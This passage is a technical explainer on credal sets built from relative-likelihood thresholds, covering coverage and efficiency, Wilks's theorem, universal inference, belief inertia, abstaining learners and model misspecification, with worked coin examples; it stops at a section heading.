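# Credal sets of plausible models: how an AI system could report what its data leave undecided, and abstain

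## Credal sets and the relative-likelihood threshold

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that are all considered plausible. Most classifiers output one distribution for each input, such as 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% fox. A classifier that outputs a credal set instead gives a range for each class, such as 40% to 90% for cat. A wider range indicates that the training data leave more undecided. When the ranges are wide, a system built on the classifier can list several answers or decline to give one.

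One method for building the set comes from classical statistics. It keeps every model that explains the training data nearly as well as the best available model, then collects the predictions these models make for the new input. A threshold α, between 0 and 1, defines "nearly as well".

### Two meanings of 50%

A classifier might output 50% for heads because thousands of tosses have shown that the coin lands heads half the time, or because nobody has tossed it at all. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) explains why the output is the same in both cases. A Bayesian learner starts with weights on the possible models (the prior), revises them using the data (the posterior), and predicts by taking the weighted average of the models' predictions. That average is 1/2 whether all the weight is on the fair coin or spread evenly over every coin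 from two-tailed to two-headed.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, and more data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right, and more data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example of purely epistemic uncertainty is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A reader who knows no Swahili might give each answer 50%, as for a coin toss, but a dictionary would remove the uncertainty. The border between the two kinds depends on what the learner can observe. A camera that measured the coin's spin at release would make part of the toss predictable, though the model would be harder to learn.

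The difference between a coin known to be fair and an untested one doesn't matter to someone who must call heads or tails now, as Bayesians often point out, but it does matter to someone who can decline, wait, or toss the coin a few more times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the problem in terms of bets. If a person's belief is a single number and one side of a bet has negative expected value, the other side has positive expected value. At least one side is therefore always acceptable, so the person cannot refuse both sides of a bet on an untested coin, whatever the odds.

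Some defenders of single probabilities reply that 0.5 simply is suspension of judgement. Others reply that the difference lies in resilience, which is how little an opinion moves in response to new data. One more head barely changes the opinion of someone who has watched a hundred tosses, but it changes a novice's a good deal. That seems right about the learner, but it doesn't help a user who receives only "50%".

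### From one distribution to a set

The encyclopedia describes a credal set as a committee in which each distribution represents one member's opinion. The set contains only 0.5 for a coin known to be fair, and the whole interval from 0 to 1 for the untested coin. Theorists usually also require the set to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set, and closed, meaning that the set includes its boundary.

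The set can be summarised for any outcome by its lower probability, which is the smallest probability that any member gives to the outcome, and its upper probability, which is the largest. Both are 0.5 for the fair coin, while for the untested coin they are 0 and 1. A wide gap between them does not always mean that there is little evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which two equally reliable witnesses testify about the coin, one reporting a bias towards heads and the other a bias towards tails. The gap is wide in this case even though there is plenty of evidence.

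A credal set that starts with every possible prior needs a rule for dropping the extreme ones, because ordinary Bayesian updating will not narrow it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman relay the argument. Some priors are so extreme that no finite run of tosses will shift them. Updating every prior on the observed tosses therefore leaves the set about as wide as it was, and the learner never learns anything.

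### Likelihood and the threshold

The likelihood of a model is the probability that it gives to the data that actually turned up. For a classifier h and N training examples, with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on and labels y₁, y₂ and so on, it is a product:

L(h) = p(y₁ | x₁, h) × p(y₂ | x₂, h) × … × p(yN | xN, h)

Among all the models that the learner could have chosen (the model class), one has the highest likelihood. Call this best-fitting model ĥ; statisticians call it the maximum-likelihood estimate. The relative likelihood of any other model is its likelihood as a fraction of the best one's:

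γ(h) = L(h) / L(ĥ)

The relative likelihood γ(h) equals 1 for the best-fitting model and falls towards 0 as the fit gets worse. A model h counts as plausible when γ(h) is at least the threshold α. The set of plausible models is called the α-cut.

Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, illustrate the idea with ten tosses of a fair coin. A model here is just a number θ, the chance of heads. Six of the ten tosses came up heads, so the likelihood is

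L(θ) = θ⁶ × (1 − θ)⁴

which peaks at θ = 0.6, where it is about 0.00119. For the fair coin, θ = 0.5, it is about 0.00098. The fair coin's relative likelihood is therefore 0.82. Set α at 0.9 and the fair coin is out, although it is the truth. Set α at 0.8 and it is in.

The endpoints of the interval are the values of θ whose relative likelihood equals α. The plausible chances of heads run from about 0.53 to 0.67 at α = 0.9, and from about 0.30 to 0.85 at α = 0.147. The reason for using 0.147 is that it reproduces the textbook 95% confidence interval when the sample is large and the model has one parameter, as this one does.

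Now toss the coin 1,000 times and get 600 heads. The best fit is still 0.6, but at α = 0.147 the interval shrinks to about 0.57 to 0.63, and the fair coin's relative likelihood drops to about two in a billion. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, write the threshold for counted data in a form that makes the reason visible. With n tosses, the plausible values are those satisfying

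KL(0.6 ‖ θ) ≤ log(1/α) / n

The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between two distributions. For this coin it is 0.6 × log(0.6/θ) + 0.4 × log(0.4/(1 − θ)), with natural logarithms. The fair coin's mismatch is 0.0201. With ten tosses, the largest allowed mismatch is 0.0105 at α = 0.9, which excludes the fair coin, and 0.0223 at α = 0.8, which includes it. With a thousand tosses at α = 0.147, the limit is only 0.0019, so the fair coin is excluded. For a fixed α, the limit is inversely proportional to the number of tosses. Since the mismatch grows roughly with the square of the distance from 0.6, a hundred times as many tosses make the interval about ten times narrower.

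With no tosses, every model has relative likelihood 1, so the set is the full range from 0 to 1 whatever the value of α. This is the right result for an untested coin. After a single toss that lands heads, the best-fitting model is a two-headed coin, and α = 0.9 leaves only chances of heads between 0.9 and 1. One toss is too little evidence for that conclusion. A strict threshold on so little data gives a narrow range that may well exclude the true chance of heads, which is the failure the set was supposed to prevent.

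### Coverage and efficiency

There are two things to want from a credal set, and they pull against each other. It should contain the true distribution, and it should be small enough to be of use. Löhr and colleagues score the two separately. Coverage is the share of inputs for which the set contains the true distribution. Efficiency is one minus the average width of the per-class intervals:

efficiency = 1 − average of (upper probability − lower probability)

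where the average runs over all classes and all inputs. A high efficiency means small sets. For a coin the interval for tails is the mirror image of the interval for heads, so efficiency is just one minus the width of either.

Coverage is measured over many cases. Suppose many fair coins are tossed ten times each, and an interval is computed for each coin from its own tosses. At α = 0.9, the interval includes 0.5 only for coins that gave exactly five heads, which is about a quarter of the coins. At α = 0.8, it also includes 0.5 for coins that gave four or six heads. At α = 0.147, it includes 0.5 for coins that gave three to seven heads.

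| α | Plausible chance of heads after 6 heads in 10 | Efficiency of that interval | Coverage over the crate of fair coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.528 to 0.669 | 0.86 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.495 to 0.699 | 0.80 | 66% |
| 0.147 | 0.300 to 0.854 | 0.45 | 89% |

The last figure is 89% rather than 95% because the match with the textbook confidence interval holds for large samples, and ten tosses is a small sample.

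Lowering α can add models to the credal set but never remove them, because any model that passes a strict threshold also passes a looser one. Coverage therefore cannot fall, and efficiency cannot rise. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) state this as a formal result in *Efficient Credal Prediction Through Decalibration*.

This leaves many pairs of predictors with no winner under the usual Pareto comparison, in which one predictor beats another if it is at least as good on both scores and strictly better on one. In the crate of coins, α = 0.8 has more coverage than α = 0.9 but less efficiency, so neither beats the other. Which is preferable depends on how much harm misses and vague answers do, and that differs between medical diagnosis and spam filtering. However, α = 1, which keeps only the best-fitting model, does beat α = 0.9 in this crate. Both cover exactly the coins with five heads,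 for 25% coverage, but α = 1 gives narrower intervals.

The crate is an unusually easy test because we know the coins are fair. A photograph in a training set normally comes with one label, without the true distribution over labels, so we can't compute coverage for most datasets.

### From plausible models to one prediction

A coin has no input. A classifier does, and models that fit the training data equally well may agree about one input and disagree about the next. The threshold applies once, to the training data. After that, each new input x goes through every plausible model, and the resulting distributions form the prediction for x:

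Q(x) = { p(· | x, h) : γ(h) ≥ α }

The width of a credal set depends on the model class as well as the data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with models that are rectangles, each labelling the points inside it positive and the points outside it negative. The data are free of noise, so a rectangle remains a candidate only if it classifies every training point correctly. If the learner may use only upright rectangles, all the remaining candidates label one query point positive and another negative, but they give different labels to a third. If the learner may also tilt the rectangles, the candidates give conflicting labels to all three points, even though the data are the same. A richer model class therefore needs more data to narrow the set.

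The distributions in Q(x) are scattered points, and two common ways to turn them into a proper credal set are to take their convex hull or to draw a box around them. Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and foxes has just two plausible models, and for some photograph one outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the other (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). The convex hull contains these two distributions and every blend of them, such as the halfway point (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The box considers each class separately and contains every distribution with cat between 0.2 and 0.6, dog between 0.3 and 0.5, and fox between 0.1 and 0.3. It therefore includes (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), which is neither model's prediction nor a blend of the two. The box always contains the hull, and with only two classes they are identical, so the coin example does not distinguish them.

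Löhr and colleagues (2025) use boxes because they make the later calculations easier. By the paper's own formula, a box and a hull get the same efficiency score, since they have the same lowest and highest probability for each class. Löhr and colleagues are right that boxes are larger than necessary, but wrong to suggest that hulls would be more efficient. Because the box is larger, it also has at least as much coverage, so it can never score worse than the hull on these two measures, even though it includes distributions that no plausible model supports. This matters when interpreting a benchmark that mixes the two constructions.

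### Posteriors and conformal sets

Alternatives to credal sets include Bayesian posteriors and conformal prediction. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, covers all three, among others.

A Bayesian posterior needs a prior and returns a weight for every model. With an even prior over all coins, six heads in ten tosses gives a 58% chance of heads on the next toss. With a prior worth 50 earlier heads and 50 earlier tails, it gives 51%. The relative-likelihood set needs no prior, which its advocates emphasize, but it also gives no weights. At α = 0.147, it counts both a coin with a 31% chance of heads and a coin with a 60% chance as plausible, although the data favour the second by about six to one. The choice of α also creates a sharp cutoff, excluding a model just below the threshold while fully including one just above it.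 Anyone who objects to priors as arbitrary therefore has to explain why choosing α is more acceptable.

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels rather than a set of distributions. If the order of the examples carries no information, the set is guaranteed to contain the true label at a rate fixed in advance, say 95%. For a coin known to be fair, meeting that guarantee means listing both heads and tails on nearly every toss. Listing both is also sensible for the next toss of an untested coin, so a list of labels cannot distinguish chance from ignorance any better than a prediction of "50%" can.

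### Origins, and the step to neural networks

The philosopher Isaac Levi argued from the 1970s for representing belief by convex sets of probabilities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* recounts, he thought that declining to give a single probability could be a clear-headed judgement that the evidence did not warrant one. Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* built a theory of statistics on such sets. The method's use of likelihood goes back to the statistician Allan Birnbaum. Giere's *Allan Birnbaum's Conception of Statistical Evidence* (1977) describes the stir that Birnbaum's 1962 paper caused by claiming to derive the likelihood principle from two assumptions that many non-Bayesians already held. The principle is roughly the view that data bear on models only through their likelihoods. By 2014,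 machine-learning researchers had applied relative likelihood to simple models such as logistic regression. The 2025 paper by Löhr and colleagues applied the threshold to neural networks.

That step requires compromises because nobody can check every possible setting of a network's weights. The 2025 method trains one network as well as it can and treats it as the best-fitting model. It then trains a group of networks, 20 in the main experiments, and stops each one when its relative likelihood reaches an assigned target between α and 1. Networks trained in the ordinary way tend to cluster around the best fit. To spread them out, the method starts each one with a heavy bias towards a particular class, so that the group covers every possible answer at first and narrows during training. The paper leaves open how many networks are needed to approximate the true set well. The definition is also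 very strict for large training sets if taken literally. With 50,000 images and α = 0.147, a model's average log-likelihood per image can be only about 0.00004 below that of the best-fitting model.

Hofman, Löhr and colleagues avoid the retraining. Their method takes a single trained network and raises its score for one class, then lowers it, until the relative likelihood on the training data reaches α. The probabilities covered by these shifts form the interval for that class. The method needs little enough compute to use on large pretrained models. But the training data as a whole determine the size of the shift, which is the same for every input, so the interval depends only on the network's original probability. Two photographs that both get 50% for cat receive the same interval, even if the training data contain thousands of pictures like one of them and none like the other. The October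 2026 method of Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues gives them different intervals. It counts the training examples that resemble the new input, weighted by how close they are, and uses that count as n in the coin formula above, so an input with few similar examples gets a wide interval.

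## What can be proved when the true model is in the class

A model class is well-specified if it contains the process that generated the data. If it does, and the true model also passes the threshold α, then the credal set Q(x) contains the true distribution for every input x at once. To prove coverage, we therefore only need to bound the chance that the true model falls below α.

Hofman and colleagues' nesting result, that lowering α never shrinks the set, holds whether or not the class is well-specified. As α approaches 0, the intervals widen to cover every model that gives the training data a likelihood above zero. If the class is well-specified, there is therefore always some α low enough to include the true model. How low α must be depends on how far the true model's likelihood usually falls below that of the best-fitting model.

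### Wilks's theorem and the number of parameters

The statistician Samuel Wilks worked this out for large samples in 1938. Let h* be the true model and d the number of free parameters in the class. As the sample grows, the distribution of

−2 log γ(h*)

approaches the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of d squared standard normal variables. For 95% confidence, find the value c that this distribution exceeds 5% of the time, and set α = exp(−c/2).

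| Free parameters | α for 95% confidence | Confidence at α = 0.147 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.147 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 85% |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 5% |
| 100 | 10⁻²⁷ | practically 0 |

Each free parameter lets the best-fitting model match some of the noise in the sample, which raises its log-likelihood above the true model's by half a unit on average. With 100 parameters, the true model's log-likelihood is about 50 units lower, so its relative likelihood is typically around 10⁻²². A threshold of α = 0.147 is cautious for a coin, which has one parameter, but here it would exclude the true model almost every time. The same α therefore gives very different levels of confidence for classes of different sizes.

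Wilks's theorem also needs regularity conditions, which *Universal Inference* (Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan, 2019) sets out. Among other things, different parameter values must give different distributions, the likelihood must vary smoothly, and the data must carry some information about every direction in parameter space. Löhr and colleagues (October 2026) cite the theorem to justify treating the α-cut as a confidence region, provided regularity conditions hold. They don't hold for a neural network, because swapping two hidden units along with their weights changes the parameters but not the predictions. The theorem therefore can't be used to assign a confidence level to any α for a network.

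The local method in the same paper avoids part of this problem because its only unknown is the distribution over the K classes at a single input x, which has K − 1 free parameters. With ten classes, the 95% threshold would be about 0.0002. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the method uses labels from nearby training examples, whose true distributions may differ from the one at x.

### Universal inference

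Wasserman and colleagues avoid the regularity conditions by splitting the data. Their method fits a model ĥ₁ to one half, D₁, in any way the analyst likes. It then turns to the other half, D₀, and keeps every model h with

L₀(h) ≥ α × L₀(ĥ₁)

where L₀ is the likelihood on D₀. The resulting set contains the true model with probability at least 1 − α, at any sample size.

The proof takes a few lines. Once D₁ is fixed, so is ĥ₁. Average the ratio L₀(ĥ₁)/L₀(h*) over all the data sets D₀ that the true model could generate, weighting each by its probability under h*, which is L₀(h*) itself:

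Σ L₀(h*) × L₀(ĥ₁) / L₀(h*) = Σ L₀(ĥ₁) ≤ 1

When the ratio is averaged over data sets drawn from the true model h*, the likelihood of h* cancels. This leaves the sum of the probabilities that ĥ₁ gives to different data sets, which is at most 1. Since the ratio is non-negative, Markov's inequality implies that it exceeds 1/α with probability at most α. The method excludes h* only when this happens, so it excludes the true model with probability at most α.

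A model fitted to D₀ would have adapted to the noise in D₀, and the average could be far above 1. Because ĥ₁ is fitted to other data, the guarantee doesn't depend on the number of parameters, and α = 0.05 means 95% confidence for a class of any size. The guarantee still requires the class to contain the true model, as *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models* (2023) stresses.

This guarantee comes with a wider set. If the ten coin tosses with six heads are split into two halves with three heads each, the plausible chances of heads at α = 0.05 run from 0.13 to 0.96, compared with 0.30 to 0.85 under the large-sample threshold. Wasserman and colleagues also describe a version without a split, which replaces L₀(ĥ₁) with the average likelihood of all the models under some prior. With an even prior, the same ten tosses give 0.19 to 0.92. The coverage guarantee holds for any prior fixed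 in advance, though a bad choice makes the set wider.

For the mean of a bell-shaped distribution in 100 dimensions, the formulas in *Universal Inference* give a confidence region with about 1.8 times the classical radius. Repeating the split many times can shrink the region. *Gaussian Universal Likelihood Ratio Testing* (2021) puts the squared radius of the best such variant at about 3/2 of the classical one in high dimensions, so the radius is only about 22% larger. *Universal inference for variance components* (2025) restates a further improvement, which replaces 1/α with U/α, where U is a random number between 0 and 1. This shrinks the set and keeps the guarantee, but two analysts with the same data can then report different sets, which is odd for a system meant to tell users what the data leave undecided.

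For well-behaved models this extra width brings little benefit, since Wilks's theorem already works there. The method is useful mainly for irregular models. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives the example of testing whether a density is log-concave (roughly, single-peaked without heavy tails), for which statisticians know no other valid test. In principle the method's guarantee covers neural networks too, but it applies to the full set of models that pass. A sample of 20 trained networks can miss the true distribution even when the full set includes it.

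### Recalibrating the relative likelihood

The statistician Ryan Martin keeps all the data in one piece and corrects the score of each model instead. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, reviews the approach. For each candidate θ, pretend that θ is true and ask how often its relative likelihood would come out as low as the observed value, or lower:

π(θ) = probability, if θ is true, that γ(θ) ≤ the observed γ(θ)

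The recalibrated set contains every θ with π(θ) at least α. If the statistical model is correct, the set excludes the true θ with probability at most α, for any sample size.

If a coin lands heads six times in ten tosses, the fair-coin model has a relative likelihood of 0.82. When the coin is fair, that value is higher only if it lands heads exactly five times, which happens 25% of the time, so π is 0.75. At α = 0.05, the recalibrated set includes the fair-coin model after any result from two to eight heads. It therefore covers that model 98% of the time when the coin is fair, compared with 89% for the raw threshold of 0.147.

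Martin also wants the correction because of the false confidence theorem, which Balch and colleagues proved in 2019. For any method that turns data into an ordinary probability distribution over a continuous parameter, some false hypotheses will get high probability as often as one cares to specify. Martin illustrates this by fitting a straight line to 25 noisy points, where the true line crosses zero at −3. A standard Bayesian analysis with a default prior frequently gives high probability to the false hypothesis that the line crosses zero above −1. Martin thinks raw relative likelihood similarly fails to control such errors. With the recalibrated version, the chance of assigning a false hypothesis a lower probability above 1 − α is at most α, even if an adversary picks the hypothesis after seeing the data.

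That guarantee alone is easy to meet, as Martin points out, since a method that treats everything as possible never puts confidence in anything false. The recalibrated scores are also informative in large samples from regular models, where they come close to the classical answer. The drawback is that in most models each candidate θ needs its own simulated data sets, which takes a lot of computation when a candidate is a neural network.

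### Axioms for the relative likelihood

In *Likelihood-based belief function*, the computer scientist Thierry Denœux justifies relative likelihood without counting errors over repeated samples. He works in a theory where every model has a plausibility between 0 and 1, and the plausibilities need not add up to 1. Three principles then determine the plausibility of each model.

Under the likelihood principle, plausibility depends on the data only through the likelihood. Compatibility with Bayes' rule requires that multiplying plausibility by a prior, then rescaling, give the usual posterior, so plausibility must equal c × L(h) for some constant c. The principle of least commitment then selects the least informative remaining option, which has the largest c. Since plausibility cannot exceed 1, the largest possible c is 1/L(ĥ), and plausibility equals the relative likelihood γ(h).

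Glenn Shafer, who first proposed this measure, later rejected it. Analysing two independent samples separately and combining the results by the theory's own rule gives a different answer from pooling the data. Denœux concedes that nobody has convincingly explained the mismatch, and suggests that the combination rule may be at fault. Peter Walley and Serafín Moral also objected that someone who bets on these plausibilities as if they were upper probabilities can face a sure loss. Denœux answers that his plausibilities are not betting rates. This objection is easier to answer for the threshold method, which uses γ only to decide which models to keep, and each of those models gives ordinary probabilities.

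The axioms give a ranking but no value for α. They also conflict with Martin's correction. If the experimenter had planned to stop at the fourth tail instead of after ten tosses, and got the same six heads and four tails, the relative likelihood of the fair coin would still be 0.82. The fair coin's recalibrated score would fall from 0.75 to 0.60, because the plan changes which other results were possible. Under the likelihood principle, the plan is irrelevant. The version of universal inference that averages over a prior uses only the likelihood and still guarantees an error rate, but its intervals are wider.

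### Belief inertia

Ordinary Bayesian updating fails to narrow a set that starts with every possible prior, because the learner drops only the priors that gave the evidence probability zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as the standard rule.

A prior for the coin can be treated as a set of imaginary tosses added to the real ones. After 600 heads in 1,000 real tosses, a prior of 59,000 imaginary tails predicts heads with probability 600/60,000, or 1%. A prior with enough imaginary heads predicts 99%. More real tosses would change both predictions, but the set always contains priors with more imaginary tosses, so its range of predictions stays at 0 to 1. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, calls this belief inertia, and *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows that it persists however strong the data are.

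The philosopher James Joyce accepts inertia in the coin case, but Vallinder thinks the problem extends to nearly every belief. If the reason for using sets is to respect the evidence, the initial set has to contain everything the evidence leaves open, which at the start is almost everything. Vallinder's solution is to admit that the choice of initial set is largely subjective, but this gives up much of the advantage that sets were supposed to have over a single subjective prior.

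Seamus Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia is no issue for a large class of credal sets. One remedy, which a handout by Bradley calls "ignoring the stubborn", excludes priors that learn too slowly. If no prior may count for more than two imaginary tosses, the predicted probability of heads after 600 heads in 1,000 tosses ranges only from 0.599 to 0.601. This works, but someone has to choose the limit before seeing any data, and the choice of two is as open to challenge as a prior is.

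In 2014, the statistician Marco Cattaneo proposed a likelihood threshold for updating credal sets. His rule discards every member that gave the observed data less than α times the highest probability that any member gave it, and updates the rest. The prior worth 59,000 tails made 600 heads nearly impossible, so the rule discards it. A prior that puts all its weight on one chance of heads is a model, and for such priors Cattaneo's rule is the relative-likelihood threshold. Setting α to zero gives ordinary updating, which keeps even a member that gave the data a probability of one in a trillion on equal terms with the rest.

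The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider had used a similar threshold in *Learning Under Ambiguity* (2007) for a harder problem, in which part of the world never becomes learnable. Their example is an urn of five balls, each black or white. A coin toss settles the colour of one ball, and the other four include at least one of each colour. If the urn stays the same, repeated draws should eventually reveal its composition. In the harder case, a new administrator replaces those four balls before each draw, without knowing what earlier administrators did. The learner can still hope to discover the colour set by the coin, but can learn little from past draws about the next administrator's choice.

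Their learner therefore holds a set of theories, each pairing a prior about the fixed features with an account of how the changing features behaved at every draw. At each step it keeps the theories whose likelihood on all the data so far is at least α times that of the best theory, and updates those. In the long run, uncertainty about the fixed urn disappears, but some rightly remains when the urns change. Because the learner reapplies the threshold to the original set each time, a theory it dropped can return, and the set of retained theories can grow after a surprising draw.

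How the threshold scales with the data matters as much as its value. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* constructs a plausibility test for priors under which ambiguity may persist even with a single urn. In the coin example, a test with a fixed threshold on the average loss per toss, rather than on the ratio of total likelihoods, would keep the interval the same width however many tosses were observed.

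Dropping members weakens coherence, the requirement that a person's attitudes should not expose them to a sure loss. *Learning by Ignoring the Most Wrong* shows that a small change to the updating rule restores learning, but the resulting beliefs satisfy only a weaker form of coherence. Bradley's handout contains a proof that something must be given up, because no set of beliefs that is coherent in Walley's sense can both meet a certain invariance requirement and be sure to narrow with evidence. For a classifier that has to classify photographs, weaker coherence seems a much smaller defect than never learning.

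### Learners that ask for help

A system can also use a set that narrows with evidence to decide when to ask. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, listed this problem in its 2016 research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, as "inductive ambiguity identification". The problem is to train systems to detect and report to people the cases where the training data leave the right classification badly underdetermined.

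*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) formalizes abstention for a learner that receives inputs one at a time, possibly from an adversary. For each input, the learner must either answer to within a tolerance ε or output "I don't know". If it abstains, it sees the correct label or a noisy observation of it. The whole run counts as a failure if a single answer is wrong. The probability of failure must be at most δ, and the number of "I don't know"s must stay within a fixed limit. The framework assumes that the target function is in the learner's hypothesis class.

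With finitely many hypotheses and no noise, the system keeps every hypothesis that agrees with all the labels so far. If the remaining hypotheses agree about a new input, the system gives their answer; otherwise it asks for the label. Each requested label eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a class of size H needs at most H − 1 questions. The remaining hypotheses are the simplest form of the relative-likelihood set. Without noise, a hypothesis has relative likelihood 1 if it fits every label and 0 if it doesn't, so every α gives the same set.

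Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts fights and another prevents them. The owner wants to predict from the guest list whether tonight will be peaceful. With 20 patrons there are 380 possible pairs, so the owner needs at most 379 questions. An owner who memorised every guest list separately might need about a million.

Noise makes a cautious learner abstain more often. The bound of Li and colleagues, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), allows 738 "I don't know"s in learning a coin's chance of heads to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The shape of the class can matter even more. Forbidding errors can make an easy problem impractical, even when the true model is in the class. For example, a rule may require several yes-or-no conditions, chosen from n possible ones, to hold together. A learner that may guess the rule's answers makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while one that may never be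 wrong can need a number of questions that grows like 2 to the power n/2, which is about a million for 40 conditions.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves bounds for a learner whose actions affect what it sees next. The learner imitates a demonstrator, whom it can ask to act in its place. Its environment never restarts, whereas earlier proofs assumed restarts, such as a driving agent getting a new car after every crash.

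The imitator holds a finite or countable list of demonstrator models, with prior weights that it updates on what the demonstrator does. A model stays in the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the heavier models. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any top model assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If two top models give three actions probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the lowest values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, so the imitator asks 40% of the time. If both models instead give two actions probability 0.5 each, the imitator picks one at random without asking, because it asks only in response to epistemic uncertainty (disagreement among the top models), not aleatoric uncertainty (randomness they agree on).

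Let w be the prior weight of the true demonstrator and A the number of possible actions. The true demonstrator stays in the top set for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The reasoning resembles the proof of universal inference: on average, the inverse of the truth's weight cannot grow, so the weight is unlikely ever to fall below α. The other main bound limits the questions. Cube the probability of asking at each step, and add up the cubes over all time. The expected total is at most

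A × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

A finite total means that the probability of asking must shrink towards zero, although the number of questions can still be infinite. Cohen and colleagues also prove that events that would be sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely with the imitator in charge, as long as the truth stays in the top set. This matters most for disasters, because the result assumes no limit on how bad an event can be.

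The numerical bounds are almost useless. In the paper's toy example, the imitator helps a travel agent choose restaurants for three fussy clients, with about half a million candidate models and α = 10⁻¹⁴. If the models start with equal weight, the bound on the sum of the cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, for a run of 32,768 steps. In the simulation, the imitator asked about 487 times per run, roughly 4% of the occasions when a client needed a recommendation, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. The theorems prove that the probability of asking tends to zero and that safety carries over, but only the simulation gives evidence that this can happen with a tolerable amount of asking.

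Choosing α raises the same difficulty as with Wilks's theorem. α must be well below w, which shrinks as the class grows. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the class could be all programs that run in linear time, with a program's weight halving for each extra bit of length. A demonstrator whose shortest program takes 100 bits would then have a weight of around 10⁻³⁰, and α would have to be smaller still. They offer no general method for estimating w. They also acknowledge that in many realistic settings no model in the class will match the demonstrator exactly, and they leave open what happens when the best model is only close.

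## What can be proved when the true model is missing or too many models fit

The guarantees so far assume that the true model is in the class. When it isn't, the credal set can exclude the truth, and more data will only strengthen the exclusion. A richer class can include the true model, but a rich enough class also contains many models that fit the training data equally well and give different predictions elsewhere, so the credal set may be too wide to use.

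### Two model classes and three inputs

A learner sees two inputs, A and B, 500 times each. A is positive 450 times and B 150 times. Suppose these counts match the true rates, 0.9 and 0.3. A third input, C, never appears in training.

Each model in the first class gives every input the same probability. With 600 positives in 1,000, the calculation is the same as for the coin that landed heads 600 times, and at α = 0.147 the plausible values run from about 0.57 to 0.63. The learner reports this interval at every input, and the interval is wrong at both A and B. With a hundred times as much data in the same proportions, it would shrink to about 0.597 to 0.603.

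The second class gives each input its own probability. The intervals at A and B are sensible, but the interval at C runs from 0 to 1. A model can give C any probability without changing the likelihood of the training data, so more data on A and B would not narrow that interval.

| Model class | A (true rate 0.9) | B (true rate 0.3) | C (never seen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared probability | 0.57 to 0.63 | 0.57 to 0.63 | 0.57 to 0.63 |
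| A free probability for each input | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.26 to 0.34 | 0 to 1 |

The range from 0 to 1 is justified for C, as it was for the untested coin, but in most applications nearly every new input is like C. Two photographs are almost never identical pixel for pixel, so a class with a free probability for every possible photograph would give the full range for almost every new one. A useful class has to let the data on A and B narrow the range at C, and how much they should narrow it is an assumption that those data cannot check.

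### Closing in on the least bad model

The relative likelihood γ(h) compares a model with the best model in its own class. The best model therefore scores 1 even if it fits the data badly. In the example, the shared probability 0.6 scores 1 within its class, although its likelihood is about 10⁻⁸⁹ times that of the best model in the second class.

Let p* be the true distribution and h° the model in the class with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from it, averaged over inputs. Under mild conditions, as the number of examples N grows,

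log γ(h) / N → −[KL(p* ‖ h) − KL(p* ‖ h°)]

Only the difference between the two mismatches matters. Any model further from the truth than h° loses a fixed amount per example, so it eventually falls below every α. For the shared class, h° is 0.6 and has a mismatch of 0.205 per example, where a correct model would have 0. The formula subtracts this 0.205 from both sides of the comparison, so the width of the set does not reflect it.

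Bayesian learners have the same problem. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves that when the true model is outside the class, the posterior concentrates near the models closest to it in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show by examples that the usual assumption, that the prior gives some weight to models near the closest one, is not enough to guarantee this.

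An ordinary check of fit would catch the error here. If A really had a 0.6 chance of being positive, 500 trials would give about 300 positives, with a standard deviation of 11. The actual count was 450, nearly 14 standard deviations above that. But the check works only because someone counted A and B separately. When inputs never repeat, the analyst has to decide which ones to group together, and a bad grouping can hide the misfit.

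When the true model is missing, the set can instead aim to contain the projection, which is the model in the class closest to the truth. Park, Balakrishnan and Wasserman take this approach in *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models*. The proof of universal inference doesn't cover the projection. Their method still splits the data, as universal inference does, and fits a pilot model to one half. It uses the other half to test, for each candidate, whether the pilot is closer to the truth than the candidate is, and keeps every candidate that the test fails to reject. Since no model in the class is closer to the truth than the projection, a valid 5% test rejects the projection at most 5% of the time.

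The projection depends on the measure of distance. Kullback–Leibler divergence is unstable because it puts a model infinitely far from the truth for giving probability zero to an event that happens once in a million cases, even if the model otherwise predicts very well. Alternatives such as the Hellinger distance limit how much a rare event can add to the distance.

For the shared class, the Kullback–Leibler version gives a valid confidence set for 0.6. That set might suit a scientist who wants the best one-number summary of the data, but it doesn't help a user who asks about A.

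### Bias that looks like noise

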